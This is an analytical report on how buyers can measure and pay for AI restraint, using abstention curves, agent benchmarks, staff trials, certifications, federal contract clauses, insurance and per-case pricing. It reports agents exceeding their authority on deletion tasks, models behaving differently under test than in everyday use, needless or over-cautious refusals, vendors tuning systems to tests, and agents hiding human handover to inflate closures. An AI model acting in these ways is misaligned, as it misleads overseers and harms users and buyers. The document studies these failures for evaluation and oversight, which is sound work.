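The two rounds show how accurate a system is at two levels of coverage. A buyer who also has a confidence rating for each answer can draw a whole curve. Zhang and colleagues do this by ranking a model's answers from most to least confident, then calculating the error rate for the top answer, the top two, and so on up to the full set. The buyer can plot accuracy the same way, with coverage on the horizontal axis.

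The table gives points on such curves for the three invented systems, based on assumed results. A's 40 withheld answers, ranked from most to least confident and split into groups of ten, include 8, 6, 5 and 3 right ones. B's include 1, 1, 0 and 0. C answered everything, and its confidence ratings don't indicate which answers are right.

| Coverage | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of C |
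|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| 70% | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 86% | 67% | 75% |
| 100% | 80% | 60% | 75% |

A's curve falls slowly because many of the answers it withheld were correct. B's falls steeply because few of its answers after the first 60 were correct. C's is flat, so withholding its less confident answers would remove the same share of right answers as wrong ones. A buyer who needs 90% accuracy could get about 80 answers from A and 65 from B, but C would not be accurate enough at any setting. Wang and colleagues reduce a similar curve to a single number, the area beneath it. This is convenient for ranking models but doesn't show where curves cross, as B's and C's do at 80% coverage.

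If a product doesn't report its confidence, the buyer can ask it to rate each answer, or ask the same question several times and check how often the answers agree. The buyer should then set the cut-off using its own questions. In Moon's experiments, a cut-off set on one collection of trivia questions and applied to another sometimes did worse than never answering. The number of questions matters too. For one model, at a penalty of 3, a cut-off based on 100 graded questions lost points overall, while one based on 200 gained them.

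### Agents that should have asked

An agent can fail to ask for help when it should, or ask needlessly. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests for both. It uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential details removed, made vague or contradicted. The agent can ask a simulated colleague for help, who answers only questions about those details.

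The main score, Ask-F1, combines the share of missing details that the agent asked about (recall) with the share of its questions that were relevant (precision). It is twice the product of the two, divided by their sum. An agent that asked about 80% of the missing details, but used 50 questions of which 8% were relevant, would score 14.5%.

Trinh and colleagues also gave the agents the same tasks with every detail included, which, like requiring an answer, tests ability. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86% of the time with full information and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time. When the agents had to notice the gaps themselves, the rates fell to 5% and 39%. The agents were almost equally capable, but Claude's questions covered 61% of the missing details and Codex's covered 14%. Newer models do much better on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking,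 where Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 and Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80. The ranking doesn't specify which measure the scores use.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each task that an agent should complete with an altered version that it should decline or ask about. One of its measures counts restraint only in pairs where the agent completed the normal task, so an agent gets no credit for declining work that it couldn't have done.

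An agent may know how to do something it has no authority to do, so permission needs its own test. In one scenario from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a user asks an agent to clean up a folder. In one version the agent would move a file to the bin, and in the other it would delete the file permanently. The benchmark measures how often a model acts when most human judges would have stopped, and how often it stops when they would have acted. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly acted in 55% of the relevant scenarios and wrongly stopped in 19%, compared with 20% and 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges were three students who all agreed on only about half of the scenarios, so a buyer should use its own staff's judgement.

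Such pairs are harder to pass by accident than separate scenarios. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words, and it agreed with the judges more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models' decisions changed in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them.

Buyers should also watch the agent do the work rather than ask it what it would do. Every model in *DelegationBench* stopped to ask less often when it used the tools itself than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

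Counting an agent's questions is not enough to tell caution from incapability, because agents also ask unnecessary questions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents that consulted the user before finishing a task had 40% lower odds of exceeding their authority, after adjustment for factors such as the model used. But *PersonaCUABench* (2026) found that only 24% of agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were irrelevant.

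### Trials alongside staff

A pilot can test an agent on real work without letting it cause harm. For the first few weeks, the agent and the staff handle the same cases separately, and the agent's actions take effect only in a copy of the company's systems. The staff's decisions show which of the agent's handovers to a person were necessary. Because staff make mistakes too, a specialist should review the cases where they and the agent disagree.

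*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) suggests measures for this kind of comparison. They include the share of handovers in which human review changed the outcome or confirmed a required approval, the share of necessary handovers that the agent made before acting, and the seconds of human attention per authorised action.

The buyer should weigh these results by cost. Suppose 24 invoices in a trial need a person's attention. Agent D hands over 36 invoices, including 18 of the 24, and agent E hands over 16, including 12 of the 24. Both have an Ask-F1 score of 60%. If a needless handover costs $5 of staff time and a missed one costs $200, D's mistakes cost $1,290 and E's cost $2,420. D is the better choice even though half of its handovers were needless.

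Once the agent seems safe, the buyer can assign live cases at random to staff alone or to staff and agent together. Unlike a trial on copied cases, this shows whether handovers come in time. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, compared chats that began with an AI agent with chats that people handled throughout. Customer ratings were 0.858 points lower when the agent worked without human help. The drop was larger when a person took over after software had detected frustration, and smaller when staff stepped in on their own initiative. The frustrated customers may have had harder problems, but the results suggest that a late handover may not repair the customer's experience.

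### How these tests can fail

Vendors may tune their products to a test by training them to say "I don't know" more often or to recognise the style of the unanswerable questions. It is harder to make a weak system answer correctly when the buyer requires an answer, so this part of the test meets Spence's condition that a signal must be harder for weaker types to send. But a vendor that sees the first-round questions in its logs could look up the answers before the second round, so the buyer should run the two rounds close together, on the version it will receive, and write new questions for the next purchase. Trinh and colleagues similarly keep 100 of their 300 tasks private.

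A system may also behave differently in a test than in everyday use. A stated scoring rule makes a question look like part of an exam, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how confident an answer must be. Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a system answers. Moon trained a model to abstain when unsure, and at a stated threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words, the model answered more than 90%. Buyers should test with the instructions their staff will use and mix some test questions into ordinary work. If the system abstains much more often in the formal test than at work, the test result is a poor guide to its everyday behavior.

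Buyers should exclude some refusals from the required-answer round. If a payroll assistant declines to reveal a colleague's salary because a rule forbids it, forcing an answer would expose private data without measuring the assistant's caution. The buyer can test the rule by having one employee with permission and one without make the same request. Such cases are easier to sort if the system records why it declined. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has agents choose a category such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on their authority. The buyer should check a sample of the agent's choices, because a vendor could otherwise keep weak answers out of the test by labelling them as policy refusals.

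For small buyers, the main cost is staff time. Kalai and colleagues' four-model experiment cost $2,778.56 in computing, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to its code. That works out to about 16 cents per question per model, including repeated runs and grading, so 150 short questions would cost around $25 per system. But if each question takes ten minutes to write and check, the set takes 25 hours of staff time, and a specialist still has to grade the answers.

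A smaller test is sometimes enough. With 50 answerable questions, A and B would each decline about 20, and A would get about 11 of those right and B about 1. The confidence intervals, 34% to 74% and 1% to 24%, still don't overlap. With 25 questions, each would decline about 10, and the intervals would overlap if A got 5 right and B got 1. Real systems will often be closer together than A and B, so a small clinic could start with 50 questions and write more if the result is unclear. Several clinics could also write questions together, as long as they keep them from the vendors.

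## Certificates, contract terms and payment by result

A certificate could spare each buyer the cost of running such tests. An outside organisation would test a system once and publish how many answers were right, wrong or withheld. Existing certificates, however, mostly cover how a company manages risk or whether its product does harm, so a vendor can earn one without anyone counting how often its system withholds answers needlessly. Contract terms usually have the same gap, but paying by result can close much of it.

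### What four schemes examine

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A certification body checks whether the organisation identifies risks, makes someone responsible for them and reviews its own work. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard covers this management system, not the behaviour of an AI agent. A vendor that recorded its product's false answers and followed a plan to reduce them could hold the certificate while the product still guessed often.

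AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to testing restraint. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. One mandatory requirement is that outside experts test the agent for hallucinations at least every three months. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, the experts' report should describe the method, the findings and the progress of any repairs. Another requirement covers safeguards against hallucination. Prediction Guard, which sells such safeguards, quotes the expected evidence in its guide *AI grounding verification* as "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". A buyer can tell from that evidence that the agent's answers go through a check, but not how many good answers the check blocks.

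LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* summarises all 49 controls in the January 2026 version. None measures abstention, over-refusal or the timing of handovers, and none requires a minimum share of right answers, so an agent that declined every question could get a perfect score on the hallucination tests. Outside testers do check whether the agent strays into forbidden subjects, such as unsanctioned healthcare advice, but that only tests whether it follows a rule. Other controls require the vendor to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to let people intervene.

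The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) recognises that handovers can go wrong. Its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, lists "inadequate escalation" among the failures that banks should record. *AIUC-1 Certification*, from Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, names weak escalation controls among the risks that the standard covers. But the AIUC submission describes human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control, which applies only where someone selects it. A buyer would need to ask for the quarterly test report and check whether it counts declined questions.

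Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent the certificate covers. The vendor could get a version with a high confidence threshold certified, then sell one with a lower threshold. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions, tools and data the audit covered.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider sells a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. For most high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself. Outside bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems, and products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and design it so that people can oversee and override it. Neither duty involves counting how often the system abstains. Many workplace assistants are not high-risk under the Act and need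 no assessment.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor will check whether the developer complied with the state's safety law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's obligations mainly concern catastrophic risks, so an auditor could find a developer fully compliant even if its model invents notice periods.

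The Illinois rules on auditor independence are stricter than those of most voluntary schemes. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result and the two can have no other financial ties, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor also gets unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A scheme that did test restraint could copy the rules on both independence and document access.

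| Scheme | What it examines | Who assesses | Who pays | Does it score restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Certification body | The organisation | No |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's safeguards and test results | AIUC tests; an auditor reviews the evidence | The vendor | Hallucinations, but not abstentions |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system's compliance with the Act | Usually the provider itself | The provider | No |
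| Illinois audits | A large developer's compliance with state safety law | Independent auditor | The developer | No |

### How people react to labels

A label can change what people think of a system even if it covers nothing they care about. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. Labels increased trust and willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about the model's performance.

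*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reported less encouraging results for certifiers. Seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, except among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. The two studies may disagree because they used different labels and tasks. Both measured trust, but neither tested whether a label helped people choose the more reliable of two systems.

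If labels raise trust most where the stakes are highest, a vague label could do harm. A hospital manager who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might assume that someone has checked how often the product invents a dose. Professional buyers, unlike the people in these studies, can ask for the audit report, but it helps only if someone reads it.

### Why certifiers may reveal little

Certifiers have their own interests, which *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models. In the model, a single certifier can measure quality perfectly. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and each seller then decides whether to apply.

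Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, buyers value each product at its quality, and sellers have no other use for their products. The certifier charges slightly less than 1 and gives every applicant the same certificate. Buyers assume that uncertified products are worth 0, and they pay 1, the average quality, for certified ones. Every seller applies, because the certificate raises the product's price by slightly more than the fee. The certifier collects nearly all the money buyers spend, and buyers learn nothing about which products are better. If some products were worse than useless, the certifier would exclude them and still give all the others the same certificate.

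Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but he assumes that they report their measurements truthfully. Competing auditors could instead win customers by looking less closely. Zeltser warns that firms promising "fast and easy" audits have damaged the credibility of SOC reports, an older kind of audit of service companies. A vendor seeking AIUC-1 certification picks its own auditor from firms that AIUC accredits. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers one such audit, which covers a company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Having several auditors lets vendors choose on price and working style, but buyers still get only one measure of quality because every auditor applies the same standard.

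Lax certification can attract untrustworthy applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared the seals on websites with independent data on the sites' safety. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little checking, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. BBBOnline had somewhat stricter requirements, and its seal was a modest sign that a site was trustworthy.

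A certificate for cautious AI could have the same problem if vendors earned it by describing their safeguards. The vendor of the reckless system C would have more use for it than the vendor of A. A certifier would be harder to fool if it required systems to answer the questions they had declined and published the counts. Business buyers also have more time than online shoppers to check what a certificate is based on, so Edelman's result shows the risk of weak checks but does not mean that every AI certificate would fail.

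AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's criticism that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares AIUC to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. That gives AIUC a reason to catch reckless agents but not overcautious ones, because nobody files an insurance claim when an agent hands over a case it could have closed.

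### Federal contracts and the duty to admit uncertainty

Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, requires language models bought by US agencies to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This requirement is part of "truth-seeking", the first principle in an order mainly about ideological bias. The budget director's instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), require new contracts for language models to address it, except in national security systems.

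The wording covers only part of what a buyer would want. It applies when the available information is poor (Backus and Little's unsolvable questions), for example when two versions of an agreement give different notice periods. It does not clearly apply when the information is good but the model doesn't know it (their incompetent expert). A model can also acknowledge uncertainty without abstaining. A vendor could add "please verify this information" to every reply, and users still wouldn't know which replies to verify.

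Agencies can satisfy the memo without testing for any of this. They must at least ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the instructions that govern how the model responds when information is incomplete, and for benchmark scores that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones. Those scores would come closest to measuring restraint, but they are optional, and the vendor runs the tests.

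Lawfare fairly criticises the memo for leaving unclear how anyone would establish that an answer is accurate. Its argument that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual goes too far, since Wang and colleagues found that withholding a model's low-confidence answers reduced its losses on a difficult test. A model's confidence can help identify its errors, even though it cannot prove that an answer is true.

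The duty was weaker by the time it reached a contract. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) repeats the original principle in its definitions. In the clause that officials must insert in contracts, however, truth-seeking means producing factual and accurate outputs "with documented limitations". A vendor can document limitations in a manual while the product answers every question with complete confidence. Another sentence may help, because it forbids the contractor to configure a system in a way that misrepresents the limits of its reliability. An official could argue that presenting guesses as facts does that.

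The department also tells its officials to set minimum accuracy thresholds in requests for bids. These would again favour system C over A if they measured plain accuracy. The clause requires tests with ambiguous questions, but their purpose is to detect political bias. Users must have a way to report problems such as biased, harmful or incorrect outputs, but the examples do not include needless abstentions.

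The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, nearly adopted a rule that might have discouraged caution. Its draft clause from March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have required systems to acknowledge uncertainty but barred them from refusing to produce outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The ban was probably aimed at refusals based on a vendor's ethical or safety rules. But withholding any answer below 80% confidence is arguably a discretionary policy too, so a cautious vendor might have had to switch off its confidence filter.

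Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA removed the ban on refusals in June. They advised contractors to record the government questions that commercial models declined, as evidence in case of a dispute. The buyer could also use this record by giving the same questions to an expert.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually, whereas the June draft required them to ensure it. The same sentence of the clause contains the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, but it is unclear whether reasonable efforts are enough to meet that duty. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature of the product, according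 to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and overrides any conflicting terms of service.

The most useful provision for detecting restraint is the government's right to run its own automated assessments of a model, including for truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government". Officials could use this right to run both rounds of the test described earlier, but they don't have to, and an official who counted only wrong answers would reward a model that declined too much. The government may also suspend use of a model at any time. If it ends an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. That is a large penalty for a serious breach, but it doesn't rise with each wrong answer, so it does little to help a vendor decide where to set a confidence threshold.

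### Warranties and insurance

A warranty can reveal quality if it combines a minimum number of answers with a payment for each error, as in the earlier example. Under the Department of Energy's clause, the contractor instead warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes to promote factual, grounded outputs". The vendors of A, B and C could all sign that truthfully and at about the same cost, so it would not help the department choose between them. If outputs are repeatedly inaccurate, the contractor must take corrective measures at no extra charge. If it fails to do so, the department may withhold payment for the affected work. Both remedies apply only after officials have noticed a pattern of errors.

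Vendors have reasons to avoid a stronger warranty. They don't control which questions the buyer's staff will ask, and a buyer who receives money for each error has a reason to dispute correct answers. The two sides could agree in advance on an independent specialist to judge disputed answers, and could limit the warranty to certain kinds of question. The buyer would also learn from these limits where the vendor trusts its product, for example if the vendor would cover questions about employment contracts but not leases.

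Insurance brings in a third party with its own money at risk. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. A vendor guarantees its customers a level of performance, and the insurer covers the cost if the system falls short. Armilla, a Canadian startup, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Financial Times reported that the policy could pay out if the share of a chatbot's information that was correct fell from 95% to 85%.

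This protects a buyer only against a system that gets worse. A chatbot that was wrong 15% of the time from the start would not have declined, so the buyer could not claim. Whether the buyer can claim also depends on how the policy defines 95%. Suppose system A's vendor made it answer all 100 questions instead of declining some out of caution. The share of its answers that were correct would fall from 97% to 80%, but its plain accuracy would rise from 58% to 80%, so the same change could look like a serious failure or an improvement. The policy should count errors among the answers given and also set a minimum coverage. Otherwise the vendor could avoid a claim by answering only the easiest questions.

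A buyer's ordinary insurance may not cover AI errors. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A company whose insurer adopts them may have to buy separate cover, and insurers' questions about testing and human approval could then influence which AI product it chooses. Like AIUC, other insurers pay for wrong answers but not for wasted staff time, so they will tend to favour cautious products, whether or not the caution is warranted.

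### Paying for each closed case

Buyers of customer service AI can reward restraint more directly, because vendors often charge by the case. Suppose a company pays $6 in staff time whenever an AI agent hands a case to a person, and loses $30 whenever the agent closes a case with a wrong answer. A right answer costs it nothing. If the agent has a chance *p* of being right, answering costs 30(1 − *p*) dollars on average. That is less than $6 only if *p* is above 80%.

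A vendor that earns $1 for every closed case and nothing for a handover has no such threshold. A closure with a 10% chance of being right earns the same $1 as one that is certain to be right, so the vendor earns the most if the agent always answers.

A refund for wrong closures would not change this. A wrong answer would then earn the vendor nothing, the same as a handover, so guessing would still pay, as it does under plain accuracy scoring. To discourage guessing, the contract must leave the vendor worse off after a wrong closure than after a handover. If the vendor returns the $1 and also pays a $4 charge, answering earns it *p* − 4(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is positive only above 80%. (If it could keep the $1, the charge would have to be $5.)

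In effect, the contract gives the vendor a sixth of the buyer's gains and losses. A correct closure saves the buyer $6 and earns the vendor $1, while a wrong one costs the buyer $24 more than a handover and costs the vendor $4. The table applies both contracts to 100 cases handled by the three invented systems and by a version of A that never hands cases over. Without AI, staff would handle all 100 cases for $600.

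| System | Right closures | Wrong closures | Buyer's costs before fees | Vendor earns at $1 per closure | Vendor earns with refund and $4 charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 2 | $300 | $60 | $50 |
| A, answering everything | 80 | 20 | $600 | $100 | $0 |
| B | 58 | 2 | $300 | $60 | $50 |
| C | 75 | 25 | $750 | $100 | −$25 |

With the flat fee, A's vendor earns $40 more by removing the agent's caution. The buyer's total cost then rises from $360 to $700, which is more than it would spend without AI. With the charge, the same change would cost the vendor $50. C's vendor would refuse the contract, because its agent is right only 75% of the time and has no useful way to tell which cases to hand over.

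A and B earn the same in either case, and here the buyer doesn't need to know which is cautious and which is incapable, because it pays for the work it receives. If it does want to know, it can offer a lower charge for wrong answers on questions where errors matter less. Suppose A's 40 withheld answers, in groups of ten from most to least confident, again include 8, 6, 5 and 3 right ones. At a charge of $1 plus the refund, A's vendor would gain by releasing the first 20, while B's vendor would gain nothing by releasing any group. So a vendor's response to a change in the charge can show whether its system was withholding good answers.

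The same charge for a wrong answer does not suit every case. If a wrong answer about cancelling an insurance policy costs $300, the agent should answer only when it is at least 98% sure, and the charge would have to be $49. A buyer could set different charges for different kinds of case, or keep the most serious ones away from the agent.

Intercom launched Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. A case counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whatever the outcome. A per-resolution price gives the vendor an immediate reason to prefer a guess to handing the case to a person, while a per-conversation price does not. Neither launch price included a penalty for the vendor if it closed a case wrongly. Large customers may have negotiated such penalties privately,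 but a buyer who accepts a standard price should not expect one.

Without a charge, a vendor's main reason for care is the risk of losing the customer, which depends on the customer finding the errors.

### When nobody notices the error

Under Intercom's definition, the vendor receives its fee when a customer leaves without asking for more help, whether the customer is satisfied, has given up or has believed a false answer. A wrong closure can therefore easily be mistaken for a right one.

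A charge for wrong closures weakens quickly when the buyer misses some of them. Suppose the vendor refunds its $1 and pays the charge for each wrong closure the buyer discovers, but keeps the $1 for each one the buyer misses.

| Share of wrong closures discovered | Vendor answers if its chance of being right exceeds (at a $4 charge) | Charge needed to restore the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | $4 |
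| 50% | 60% | $9 |
| 25% | 20% | $19 |
| 20% | 0% | $24 |
| 10% | 0% | $49 |

Once the buyer misses four errors in five, the $4 charge has no effect on the vendor's choice. A much larger charge would restore the threshold in theory, but it would give the vendor a strong reason to contest every complaint, and a run of bad luck could ruin a small vendor. The charge also has no effect if the vendor's insurance reimburses the $4 and the premium doesn't rise with the number of errors. The vendor then risks only the refund, so it will guess.

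A buyer can check a random sample of closed cases, rather than rely on complaints, and charge the vendor for the estimated number of wrong closures. Say the agent closes 10,000 cases in a month and a specialist checks 400 of them. If 24 are wrong, or 6%, the buyer estimates 600 wrong closures and deducts $5 for each, made up of the refund and the charge. The vendor receives $7,000 instead of $10,000. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.1% to 8.8%, or a deduction of $2,000 to $4,400. But each additional wrong closure still costs the vendor $5 on average, whether or not a customer complains, so the vendor's threshold stays at 80%.

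If checking a case costs $6, the same as handling one, the sample costs $2,400. The agent saves the buyer about $42,000 over the month after subtracting the harm from the 600 errors, so the buyer can afford the checks. A business with 200 cases a month would have to check most of them to get a similarly precise estimate, and might do better to collect results over a year.

The specialist must be able to recognise a wrong answer, and neither the vendor nor anyone it pays should choose the cases. The specialist will still miss some errors. A tax assistant's mistake, for example, may surface only in an audit years later, after the contract has ended. For such work the buyer could hold back part of the fee until the results are known, or have the specialist research the sampled answers from scratch, which costs more per case.

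Payment by result also gives the vendor a reason to keep customers away from staff. An agent that hides the option to speak to a person, or asks three more questions before offering it, will record more closures because more customers give up. The sample should therefore include abandoned conversations, and the specialist should count one as a wrong closure if the customer left without the help they needed.
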